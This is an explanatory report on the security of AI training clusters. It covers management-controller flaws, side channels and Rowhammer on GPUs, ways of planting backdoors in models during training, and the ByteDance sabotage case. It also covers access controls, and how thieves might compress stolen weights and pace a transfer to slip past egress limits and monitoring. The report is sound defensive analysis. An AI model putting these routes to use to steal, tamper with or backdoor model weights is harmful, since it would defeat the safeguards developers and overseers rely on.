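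An attacker normally needs a password for the controller, but CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, let an attacker on the network gain full administrator rights without one. The attacker could forge part of a web request so that the controller treated it as coming from its own server. The security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw in March 2025. According to the company's *A Historic First*, an attacker could use it to install malware or altered firmware, damage the hardware by raising the voltage, or keep a server restarting endlessly.

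AMI supplies many server makers. The Hacker News (2025) lists affected machines from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including the HPE Cray XD670, a GPU server. AMI had released a fix by 11 March 2025, but operators still had to install it.

There was no evidence of real attacks at that point. On 25 June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the vendor's fix or stop using the product, according to the US vulnerability database entry *CVE-2024-54085* (NVD). Eclypsium notes that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA names neither the attackers nor the victims, so its notice is good evidence that the flaw has been used, but not that it has been used against an AI cluster.

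An older weakness in IPMI 2.0, a common management protocol, affects even more machines. The protocol requires the controller to respond to a login attempt with a value computed from the account's password before authenticating the user. An attacker can then test password guesses against that value on their own hardware, without a limit on failed logins.

Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that answered from the public internet. Of these, 24,650 gave out a password hash before login. The researchers tested two Supermicro machines at a US company that rents out GPU servers, and both passwords had the factory format of ten random capital letters. Eight GPUs could try all 26<sup>10</sup> (about 141 trillion) such passwords in about an hour. A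 long random password largely solves the problem, since trying every combination of 16 capital letters at the same speed would take about 35,000 years.

Most training clusters presumably keep their controllers off the internet, but this doesn't help once an intruder is inside the network. Moore surveyed about 130,000 management devices on corporate networks and found that 47% gave out a password value, compared with 19% on the internet. He also found 123 new flaws with the help of language models, which processed 38 billion tokens in a month. An attacker without a password could easily exploit about 29% of the corporate devices if these flaws are counted, and 8% if they are not. Attackers can also use language models to search for flaws. The figures cover companies in general rather than AI clusters.

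Operators can turn off IPMI, replace factory passwords and install updates promptly. TechSpot also reports Moore's advice to isolate each controller's connection, because a compromised controller might attack others on a shared network. Operators have to check the wiring too. Some boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary network port, which can put the controller on the server network even if the cluster has a separate management network.

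### Rented servers and lasting firmware changes

When a customer returns a rented server, the provider normally wipes the drives and installs a fresh operating system. Neither step touches the BMC's firmware, which is on a separate chip. Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) warns that a server can pass through dozens of customers, each with direct control of the hardware while they rent it. A firmware change made by one customer may still be there for the next, even if the next one rents the whole machine.

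Eclypsium demonstrated this on IBM's cloud in 2019. Its researchers rented a server, made a small change to the BMC firmware, added a user account, and gave the server back. They then rented servers from another account until they got the same machine, which they recognised by its serial numbers. Threatpost reports that IBM's clean-up had removed the extra user but not the firmware change. The BMC's logs and root password had also carried over.

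That test is seven years old, and providers may have improved their procedures since. But *Metal-as-a-Disservice*, a 2025 DEF CON talk, found that bare-metal clouds used for machine learning were still vulnerable to decades-old attacks.

Rewriting the firmware between customers may not remove malicious changes, because the rewrite is usually done through the controller itself. Malware called iLOBleed, which researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked the installation of updates and stayed in place. Signature checks are meant to block altered firmware, but they can have flaws. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists one Supermicro board that accepted a specially crafted firmware image, though it records no exploitation. An attacker may also be able to install an older firmware version with known flaws.

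A compromise can also spread from the operating system to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). On BMCs that run the open-source software OpenBMC, someone with full control of the server can create a BMC account without knowing any BMC password, because the internal connection between the server and the BMC carries administrator rights. An intruder who escaped from a container could therefore take over the BMC and remain there after staff reinstalled the operating system. Operators can prevent this by disabling the internal connection or filtering the commands it accepts.

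Between April and July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPUs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports open BMC networks and missing security keys on InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in these clusters. Such faults let the testers see information about other customers. In one case, the testers combined several faults to run code from one customer account on another's machines, using two accounts of their own. The providers have since fixed the problems or confirmed in writing that they were doing so.

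Nanos and colleagues add that this is why frontier developers rent whole servers and generally give the provider only read access to its own systems. These measures keep other customers off the servers and limit what the provider's staff can do, but the developer still can't tell from them whether the firmware was already compromised when it received the servers.

### Traffic between the servers

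The training framework PyTorch has distributed functions that pass gradients and weights between servers. PyTorch's security policy warns that, for performance reasons, these functions have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere, so anyone who can reach them over the network can run code with the permissions of the user who started the job.

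An intruder with that much access can probably open the latest checkpoint directly, so they have little need to eavesdrop. PyTorch's developers intend the functions only for internal communication, much as Anyscale intended Ray only for closed networks. vLLM's *Security Guide* repeats the warning for vLLM, which runs finished models and can also generate answers during reinforcement learning.

The heaviest traffic often travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the software that encrypts ordinary web connections. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) explains that RoCE v2, the version of RDMA for Ethernet, has no direct support for encryption, so someone who can observe the traffic can read its contents.

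To block unwanted requests, RDMA gives each memory region a key, and the network cards check the sequence numbers of packets. But research cited in *RoCE BALBOA* found it simple to bypass these checks and hijack an existing connection. An attack called ReDMArk inserted forged packets into RDMA traffic, according to *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (2024). *NeVerMore* (2022) extended such attacks to InfiniBand and used them against storage that servers reach over RDMA, which would matter for a cluster that saves its checkpoints to such storage. In each case, the attacker must first be able to send packets into the network, for example from a compromised server.

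Network cards can encrypt traffic themselves. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), many RDMA cards include hardware encryption such as Google's PSP protocol, which requires no work from the server's processor. Researchers have proposed sRDMA, which uses small processors on the network card to encrypt and authenticate packets. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) explores using AES, a standard encryption method, with programmable switches.

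The effect of encryption on a training run is harder to estimate. Encrypting on the card takes that work off the processor, but the operator still has to manage keys for a very large number of connections. Even a small delay matters when every server has to wait for the slowest one. A developer would need to measure the slowdown on its own cluster before relying on a manufacturer's figures.

Encryption protects data on the cables and switches, but the receiving server decrypts it. In the K2 Team's layout, the whole model passes through every server during each step, so an intruder on one server could collect it even if the network is encrypted. Encryption is most useful when traffic leaves the building or crosses switches shared with other customers. On a closed network, restricting which machines can connect to the training processes would probably stop more attacks than encryption.

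### Leftover memory and links between accelerators

Customers who share an accelerator can sometimes see traces of each other's work. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on some GPUs, a program could read what the previous program had left in local memory, a small, fast working area in each part of the GPU. The researchers used this to recover a language model's responses to another user. One card in the study, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, has 84 of these areas with 64 KB each, or about 5 MB in total.

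They recovered text rather than the model's weights. Parts of the weights may also pass through local memory, but copying 2 TB this way would take at least 400,000 complete reads of that memory, and the attacker couldn't choose which part came next. Programs can prevent the leak by clearing local memory before they finish. The GPU's main memory would be far more valuable to a thief because it holds the weights themselves, so an operator should also clear it before another customer gets the GPU. Other attacks on GPU memory, such as Rowhammer, cause errors in the data instead of revealing it.

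NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, leaks information about the programs using it. Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Bridge*, showed that a program without special permissions can detect congestion that another program causes on the link, and they used the pattern to identify which application was running. They also built a covert channel, a hidden signal between two cooperating programs, that carries 45.5 kilobits per second. Sending 2 TB at this speed would take about 11 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about six milliseconds. The channel is therefore only useful for getting small amounts of data past a security barrier, and the sending program must already have that data.

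*NVBleed* (2025) obtained similar results from timing and from the GPU's performance counters. The researchers could also tell which 3D character another customer's program was drawing, even from a separate virtual machine. Neither study recovered any weights. The *NVBleed* researchers left the NVLink version in NVIDIA's A100, and the NVSwitch chips that connect larger groups of GPUs, for future work, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work on newer accelerators.

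### Electromagnetic measurement

The electromagnetic field around a chip varies slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. Researchers have used this variation since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smartcards. *BarraCUDA* (2023) used it to recover a neural network's weights and biases (constants the network adds to its sums) from an edge GPU, a small GPU for devices outside data centres. Because it recovers the weights and biases, this attack is more serious than the NVLink attacks.

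Other attacks of this kind obtain only a description of the model. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Edge TPU, cites TPUXtract, which extracts hyperparameters such as the types and sizes of the layers. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a GPU's magnetic signals to find the structure of a network. This information might interest a competitor, but it isn't enough to run the model.

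A large training cluster, with the model split across hundreds or thousands of accelerators, is a much harder target than an edge device. Recovering a trillion weights at an optimistic 1,000 per second would take about 32 years. Attackers also commonly combine many measurements of the same secret to filter out noise, which is harder if the weights change at every training step. *Kraken* (2026) studies attacks both close to the chip and from further away, so attackers may not always need a probe next to it. A state that got equipment near a cluster would still do better to target an encryption key, which is short and changes much less often than the weights.

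### Physical access and the supply chain

Someone inside the data hall could remove an unencrypted drive, connect a device to the management network, or photograph a password, all of which are easier than measuring electromagnetic fields. Supermicro prints the factory password of a BMC on a sticker on the chassis, and HPE prints it on a pull tab. Moore found photographs of HPE's labels in resale listings. He also identified 694 HPE controllers at 84 organisations that still had their factory passwords. Physical access can also help an attacker defeat trusted execution environments.

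An attacker can also get in through a component. The BMC requests descriptive data from power supplies, network cards and GPUs, and then processes it. Moore found that nothing on this path verifies which device sent the data, and that the software reading it has exploitable errors. A counterfeit part, a second-hand adapter or a network card with malicious firmware might therefore be able to attack the BMC from inside the server. Moore's list of real-world exploitation doesn't include such a case, so this route is plausible rather than common.

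Firmware suppliers are another weak point because they serve so many customers. AMI's MegaRAC source code leaked in 2021 after a break-in linked to the ransomware group RansomExx, and the leak made it easier for anyone to look for flaws. Buyers can refuse second-hand parts and, as NVIDIA recommends, ask vendors how they build, test and maintain BMC firmware. But a single buyer would find it very difficult to check every chip.

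Leftover memory and NVLink leakage matter mainly to cloud companies that divide a server among several customers. If a developer owns the machines and runs only its own jobs, these leaks are minor problems, because an attacker who can run a program on those GPUs already has access to the cluster. Electromagnetic measurement could in principle work against any cluster, but it would be a poor way to steal a large model.

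Management controllers are a serious risk for both kinds of cluster and should come first, because attackers have already exploited them and access to one management network may expose every server that holds part of the model. Unprotected training traffic comes next, because an intruder on the internal network might be able to run code as the training user. Supply-chain attacks are also a risk to both, though mostly from capable states. A developer that rents whole servers doesn't share its accelerators with other customers, but it must still trust the provider's staff and is exposed to any changes previous customers made to the firmware.

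## Could someone alter a model during training without being noticed?

There are three main ways to alter a model during training, and they require different access:

| Method | Access the attacker needs | Control over the result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a checkpoint | Write access to the storage where the run keeps its checkpoints | High, since the attacker can change any weight |
| Change the training code or settings | Permission to edit the code, or control of the software beneath it | High, and the change acts at every step |
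| Cause memory errors | An ordinary program on the same machine as the training job | Usually low, since only some bits can flip |

### Replacing a checkpoint

A training run loads a checkpoint whenever it restarts, and the run in the Lablup study crashed about every 56 hours. Someone who can write to the storage could therefore replace the checkpoint and wait for the run to restart. The attacker would have to change the 32-bit master copy of the weights but could probably leave the optimizer state unchanged, since the K2 Team's run continued even after the team discarded its optimizer state.

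Preparing the altered weights is harder. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research planted their backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights, which would be 200 million weights in a model with a trillion. To find suitable changes, an attacker normally has to train the model further, which requires enough accelerators to hold it. The real run continues in the meantime, so if the attacker swaps in an altered version of yesterday's checkpoint, the run loses a day's progress and an engineer would probably notice.

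Later training may also erase the backdoor, because neural networks tend to lose what training no longer reinforces (catastrophic forgetting). The final checkpoint is therefore the most attractive target.

Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the whole attack on a large training run, but its parts work separately. X-Force Red showed that stolen keys can be enough to replace a stored model file, and Hughes and colleagues put backdoors into models with up to 70 billion weights on machines they controlled. An attacker with write access could plausibly combine the two, unless the developer signs each checkpoint when saving it and checks the signature before loading it.

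### Changing the training code

A change to the training code acts at every step, so its effect on the weights at any one step doesn't have to survive later training. The attacker could alter the data that reaches the model, the calculation of the loss, or the learning rate. The altered code runs on the developer's own cluster, so the attacker needs no accelerators and no copy of the weights.

An attacker can alter a model during training with an account that can edit the project's source code, such as the one whose access token X-Force Red found on a shared drive. Reviewers may notice the change to the code, and the version history normally records who made it. They are less likely to notice a change in an installed library, because the project's history doesn't include it.

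The best-known accusation of this kind concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had sabotaged training on more than 8,000 GPUs and caused losses of over $10 million. An anonymous document on GitHub alleged that the intern had modified the cluster's copy of PyTorch, changed the weights of colleagues' models, and stopped their jobs at random. It also alleged that the intern attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and adjusted the code in response.

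ByteDance confirmed only part of this. It said an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project, and that it had dismissed the intern in August. It called the figures for GPUs and losses seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large models were unaffected. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The intern reportedly denied responsibility. It is unclear how the lawsuit ended.

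ByteDance did not explain in its statement how it identified the intern. The GitHub document refers to logs and says the sabotage lasted about two months. If that is right, ByteDance's engineers needed weeks to distinguish sabotage from ordinary faults, even though jobs were visibly failing. They would have had even less to investigate if the runs had finished normally and the models had contained a backdoor.

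### Rowhammer

Someone without write access to the checkpoints or the code may still be able to change the contents of memory. Servers and accelerators use DRAM, which stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Accessing a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. If a program accesses the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer. The attacking program only accesses its own memory, so the operating system allows it.

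*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show that repeated memory accesses can flip bits on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000. A flip required at least 12,300 accesses to one row within a refresh period of about 22 milliseconds. The memory's defence detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and the attack overwhelmed it with decoy rows.

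A single flip can do great damage because of the way computers store weights. A common 16-bit format has a sign, a five-bit exponent *E* and a ten-bit fraction *F*, and its value is normally

± 2<sup>*E* − 15</sup> × (1 + *F*/1024)

Flipping the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 raises *E* by 16, which multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes the weight by at most 0.1%.

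Lin and colleagues tested four sections of the card's memory for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips. They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers. Two hit the highest exponent bit, and each reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to less than 0.1%. The other two hit the fraction and had almost no effect. The models were already trained, the attacker shared the card with the victim, and the card's error correction was off. Any benchmark would reveal such a large drop in accuracy, so the attack could sabotage a model but would not go unnoticed.

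Later attacks are more powerful. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) found about 95 flips per memory section on the same type of card, compared with two in GPUHammer. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used flips to corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine the memory each program may use. An ordinary program could then read and write other programs' GPU memory. This program copied weights from a language model and then took control of the whole server.

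This removes the main limitation of using Rowhammer to alter a model, which is that the attacker can change only the few bits that happen to flip. An attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can choose which weights to change and what values to give them. However, the GPUBreach experiments did not include planting a backdoor during training.

### Error correction and high-bandwidth memory

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores a few extra bits with the data. The version on these cards can correct one flipped bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two, but three may go undetected. After the 2025 attack, NVIDIA recommended turning ECC on. ECC slows machine-learning tasks by up to 10%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, and some cloud providers leave it off.

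ECC was enough to stop the earlier attacks, but not the latest one. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. With so many flips, some fell in the same block, including 387 pairs and two triples. On an A6000 with ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained administrator rights on the server despite ECC. CyberInsider (2026) reports that NVIDIA updated its guidance in August.

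These attacks worked only on cards with GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. The accelerators used for large training runs, such as the A100 and H100, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and nobody seems to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on an accelerator with HBM. The 2025 study found no bit flips on an A100, and the 2026 study found none on an A30, which also has HBM. The GPUHammer website lists the H100 as currently unaffected.

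These results don't show that HBM is immune, because the researchers had developed their methods on GDDR6 and some newer HBM chips have built-in error correction that can hide single flips. *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports flips in HBM2 chips on test boards, outside a GPU. HBM cells can therefore flip, but it is uncertain whether a program on a training accelerator could cause this. The attacker would also have to get a program onto the accelerator, which is difficult if the developer reserves the whole cluster for one run.

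### Backdoors from memory errors

An error in memory normally disappears when the program reloads its data, but during training it can last because the next step builds on whatever the memory contains. *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) tested this by flipping bits in feature maps, the intermediate results that a network calculates from an image.

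The attack distorted the feature maps of training images with one label, and the network learned to associate the distortion with that label. The attacker then queried the finished model to find a 22 × 22 pixel patch that had the same effect. Across five image classifiers, pictures with the patch received the attacker's label 99.98% of the time on average. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by an average of 0.60 percentage points, and by 2.8 points for the smallest model.

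These experiments modelled the bit flips on Rowhammer and needed many of them. The attack flipped one bit in each channel of a feature map for every batch of 64 images. The attacked layer of the classifier VGG16 has 64 channels, so ten passes through the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset require about half a million flips. Attacking only a tenth of the batches also worked, but would still require about 50,000 flips.

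*DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) inserted a backdoor with only 11 to 49 bit flips, using Rowhammer on real memory. In its scenario, the victim fine-tunes a public image model on clean data while the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine. The attacker knows the original model and has a small part of the data, but can't see how the weights change. The attacker therefore fine-tunes several copies beforehand and looks for bits whose flips have a similar effect in all of them. Flipping bits in several rounds helps the backdoor survive catastrophic forgetting.

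The trigger worked 97.8% of the time on average across four model types and five datasets. Accuracy on normal inputs fell by only 0.1% on average, so a benchmark would be very unlikely to reveal the attack. The backdoor also remained after the victim continued fine-tuning.

DeepVenom is the clearest evidence that an attacker can plant a lasting backdoor without access to the training data, code or stored weights. But the fine-tuning in its experiments ran on ordinary processors with DDR3 or DDR4 memory, and the models were tiny by current standards. One of them, VGG16, has 138 million weights, about 1/7,000 as many as a trillion-weight model. The attacker also has to do a trial run of the victim's training beforehand. That is practical for a public image model, but very difficult for a frontier model whose starting weights are secret and whose training takes thousands of accelerators.

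### What accidental errors show about detection

Defective chips sometimes accidentally alter large training runs. Meta attributed six unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to this silent data corruption. These made up about 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

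If Meta used all 16,384 GPUs throughout those 54 days, it had one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The true rate of corruption may well be higher, because this figure includes only errors that stopped the run and that engineers traced to a defective chip.

For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of such defects. They trained the same language model on each of these servers and on a healthy one. Their software performed every calculation in a fixed order, so any difference in the results came from the defect.

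During pre-training, the loss curves of all 15 defective servers looked the same as the healthy server's, but their weights gradually drifted away from the healthy server's weights. In the worst case, the error in a single step was 5.1% of the size of the gradient. Such drift isn't necessarily harmful. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, most of the defective servers produced models about as accurate as the healthy server's.

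During fine-tuning, the loss also spiked on some servers. On one, the spike came near the end and left the model with 0% accuracy on a question-answering test, compared with 90.79% for the healthy server's model. An engineer watching the loss would have noticed these spikes, but not the drift during pre-training. Outside an experiment, the engineer would also have no healthy copy of the run to compare the weights with.

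In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into two language models with fewer than 140 million weights. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier word, hardly affected the loss at first but caused some of the largest differences at the end of training. Several other errors caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. An alarm that responds only to sudden jumps could therefore miss errors with a longer-lasting effect.

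Researchers have tested better checks. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) watched for unusual weight updates and repeated the latest training step when they found one. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Xia and colleagues calculated the queries and keys twice and compared the results. This and their other checks together slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

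These checks could also catch deliberate memory errors that affect only one of the two calculations. They would not catch a replaced checkpoint or altered training code, because both calculations would start from the same altered weights or run the same altered code, and their results would agree. Comparing one server with the others has the same weakness, because a change in shared code affects all of them equally.

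### Deliberate and random changes

Training tolerates many random errors, but this is little reassurance about deliberate ones. Suppose an error moves the weights by a small distance *d* at every step. If the direction is random each time, most of the movements cancel out, and after *n* steps the weights are about *d*√*n* from where they would otherwise be. If an attacker always pushes in the same direction, the distance is *dn*, which is 100 times as large after 10,000 steps. This is only a rough comparison, because real training partly corrects both kinds of error.

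The choice of bits matters even more. ResNet18, one of the models in the DeepVenom experiments, has about 11 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, there are roughly 10<sup>86</sup> ways to choose 11 bits to flip. Many of these combinations would do nothing and some would ruin the model, but very few are likely to create a working backdoor whose trigger the attacker knows. A defective chip would almost never flip one of those combinations by accident.

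If the developer's monitoring is public or easy to guess, an attacker can also test changes in advance to find ones that keep the loss and the size of the updates within their normal range. The studies of silent data corruption therefore probably overestimate how well the same monitoring would work against sabotage.

### From small experiments to frontier models

The memory attacks that planted backdoors during training worked only on small image classifiers. Researchers have put backdoors into much larger language models, but they had full control of the training machines. ByteDance confirmed deliberate interference with a research project, but did not confirm a backdoor or any damage to its large models. The only alterations to frontier-size models that developers have publicly confirmed seem to be accidental, such as those during the training of Llama 3 and Gemini.

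A model's size protects it much better against Rowhammer than against someone with write access. An attacker who replaces a checkpoint has to prepare a larger file for a larger model, but a change to the training code may be the same few lines whether the model has one billion weights or a trillion. A developer worried about sabotage should therefore limit who can change the checkpoints and code before improving its defences against memory errors.

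## How do access rules and limits on outgoing data protect the weights?

To steal a model, an intruder has to find a copy of the weights, get permission to read it, and send it somewhere else. Access rules make the first two steps harder. An egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time, slows the third. Access rules also help against tampering, but an egress limit doesn't, because harmful changes enter the network rather than leave it.

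### Copies, people and logins

An intruder will look for the least protected copy of the weights, so it helps to keep few copies. A developer can delete old checkpoints, evaluate models on the cluster that trained them, and search its other systems for copies that shouldn't be there. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists finding and correcting improper storage as one of its measures. These steps make theft from a forgotten backup or test machine less likely. But a training run needs the weights in accelerator memory and at least one recent checkpoint, so some copies always remain.

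Letting only a few accounts read those copies, and only for a limited time, also helps. Suppose an engineer needs the weights on two days a year. If access expires after each use, someone who steals the engineer's account can't open the weights on the other 363 days without a new approval.

Requiring a second person to approve each request stops an employee who acts alone, or an outsider who has taken over one account. It doesn't stop two colleagues who cooperate, or an administrator who can change the approval system, and it offers little protection if approvers agree to everything. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the strictest of RAND's five security levels, suggests one way to enforce the rule, which is to split cryptographic keys between people so that nobody can use a key alone.

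Two-person approval works less well for programs than for people. A training job that crashes overnight should reload its last checkpoint immediately, and waiting for two people to approve each reload would leave the accelerators idle. Developers therefore normally let the job read its own checkpoints without approval, which means an intruder who takes over the job can read them too.

People with access should log in with a physical security key. The key contains a secret that never leaves the device, and it responds only to the website it was registered with, so a phishing page can't collect anything useful. This stops attacks that use guessed, reused or phished passwords. But an intruder who controls an employee's laptop can wait for the employee to log in and then use the open session.

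### The management network and encrypted checkpoints

Someone who controls the management plane can bypass most of these rules. The management network should therefore accept connections only from a few administrators' machines. Then an intruder on a researcher's laptop can't reach the baseboard management controllers, even if those controllers have a known flaw. This restriction doesn't help against a stolen administrator account, or against an intruder who gets into a controller from the server it manages.

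Encrypting checkpoints helps protect the weights when someone reads the storage without going through the training job. Typically, the software encrypts each checkpoint with a new key, then encrypts that key with a master key and stores the encrypted key next to the checkpoint. The master key stays in a separate key management service. When a job needs the checkpoint, it sends the encrypted key to this service. The service checks the job's identity and permissions, decrypts the key, returns it, and records the request.

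With this arrangement, a thief can't use a stolen drive, a copied backup or a password that only gives access to the files. But the permissions to read storage and to obtain keys must be separate, or the encryption adds little. If the encryption also authenticates the file, the job will reject a checkpoint that someone without the key has altered, but an intruder could still substitute an older, genuine checkpoint.

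This protection ends once the job decrypts the checkpoint in host memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach an authorised accelerator, which requires special hardware support.

### Approved software and monitoring

An intruder who has reached a server will often want to run a program on it. A server with an allowlist runs only programs that the developer has approved. This blocks most ordinary malware, but an intruder can still misuse approved programs, and some of those on training servers are very flexible. Python, for example, runs almost any script it is given.

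Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in isolated parts of the network, called weight enclaves, where machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed. They would ban interactive coding there, so a researcher could not open a notebook with direct access to the weights. An intruder might still combine several approved operations to leak data, and Thiergart and colleagues note that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

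Monitoring is meant to catch intruders who get past the other controls. The system can record every time someone opens a checkpoint, requests a key or changes a permission. These records are tiny compared with the traffic between accelerators, so they largely avoid the throughput problem that the Foundation for American Innovation describes. A developer can also set up decoys, such as a fake checkpoint that no legitimate job would open. Monitoring is weakest against an intruder who uses the training job's own account, because that job routinely reads and writes checkpoints.

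### How an egress limit works

The weights of a large model are far bigger than most secrets, which makes them easier to protect. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over the network, whatever method they used.

The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 10 Gbit/s (10 billion bits per second), sending them takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. A thief who first compresses the weights from 16 bits each to 4 bits needs only a quarter of the time:

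| Limit on outgoing data | 16 bits per weight (2 TB) | 4 bits per weight (0.5 TB) | 1 bit per weight (0.125 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days |

The last column is more speculative. Developers usually compress models so that they still run efficiently, but a thief can accept a file that needs a lot of work before it is usable. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, then restored it with further training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, was only 1.6% lower than before.

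It is uncertain how well this works on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to a tenth of a bit per weight. They based that estimate on how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, and did not report testing the restored model. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a thief has to send 2 TB, or even 0.5 TB.

Compression also reduces the risk of discovery by shortening the transfer. If the defender has a fixed chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, the thief's chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. With *p* = 2% and a limit of 1 Mbit/s, the thief has about a 2% chance of getting the 16-bit weights out, 39% with 4-bit weights, and 79% with 1-bit weights. The value of *p* is only an assumption, but the example shows that a limit that looks safe for the full-size weights may be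 much too high for a compressed copy.

Ongoing training doesn't prevent a slow theft, because the thief can copy a saved checkpoint, which stays the same while the weights in the accelerators keep changing.

### What the limit has to let through

A low limit is practical only if the protected network has little to send. A system that serves finished models has to send their answers to users. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. At about six bytes per word, a million such users receive 30 GB a day, an average of 2.8 Mbit/s. The limit would have to be higher than this unless the developer compresses the text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* argues that developers should compress it, because this would allow a lower limit and text generally compresses much better than weights.

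A training cluster has fewer outside users, but it regularly sends complete sets of weights to other machines. At 1 Mbit/s, each transfer would take months. The evaluation and inference machines therefore also have to be inside the boundary where the limit applies.

Training across several sites is even harder. If the sites exchange 2 TB of gradients at every step, a limit of 1 Mbit/s makes each step take 185 days. Thiergart and colleagues propose confining each weight enclave to one building and carrying larger transfers on encrypted drives. They concede that this may make training across sites infeasible. They mention a speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day on such drives.

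### Covering every exit and reacting to alarms

A rate limit protects the weights only if it covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores them, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out. The total rate matters because a hundred connections limited to 1 Mbit/s each can together send 100 Mbit/s, which reduces the time needed to copy out the weights from 185 days to 44 hours. One forgotten backup line at 10 Gbit/s reduces it to 27 minutes.

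Data can leave through routes that are easy to overlook, including the management network, cloud storage, remote support for suppliers, and any service that collects monitoring data. A thief can also hide pieces of the weights in the model's normal answers, so the limit on outgoing data has to count legitimate traffic too. For systems that serve models, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends sending messages only in response to incoming requests, checking users' identities, and being able to revoke their access quickly.

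Encrypted backups outside the limit need particular care, because an intruder can copy one over a fast connection and then only has to get its key past the limit. A key would get through even the strictest limit in the table in a fraction of a second. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying 2 TB out of the building on a pocket-sized drive.

The developer also has to prevent the intruder from raising the limit. A router setting is weak protection if the intruder controls the router. The operator can instead install connections that physically cannot carry more data, so the limit holds even if the software is compromised.

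Even a perfectly enforced limit only delays a theft. If a thief starts sending the 16-bit weights at 100 Mbit/s at 6 p.m. on Friday, the transfer finishes on Sunday afternoon. A 4-bit copy would finish early on Saturday morning. If nobody reads the alarm until Monday, the limit will not have prevented the theft. If someone disconnects the line after an hour, the thief has 45 GB, or about 2% of the 16-bit weights and 9% of the 4-bit copy. A careful thief may send only a little each day to avoid an alarm, so the developer should also track the total over weeks or months.

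### What Anthropic introduced in 2025

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, introduced limits on outgoing data as part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its safety policy. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model required this level, but could not rule it out.

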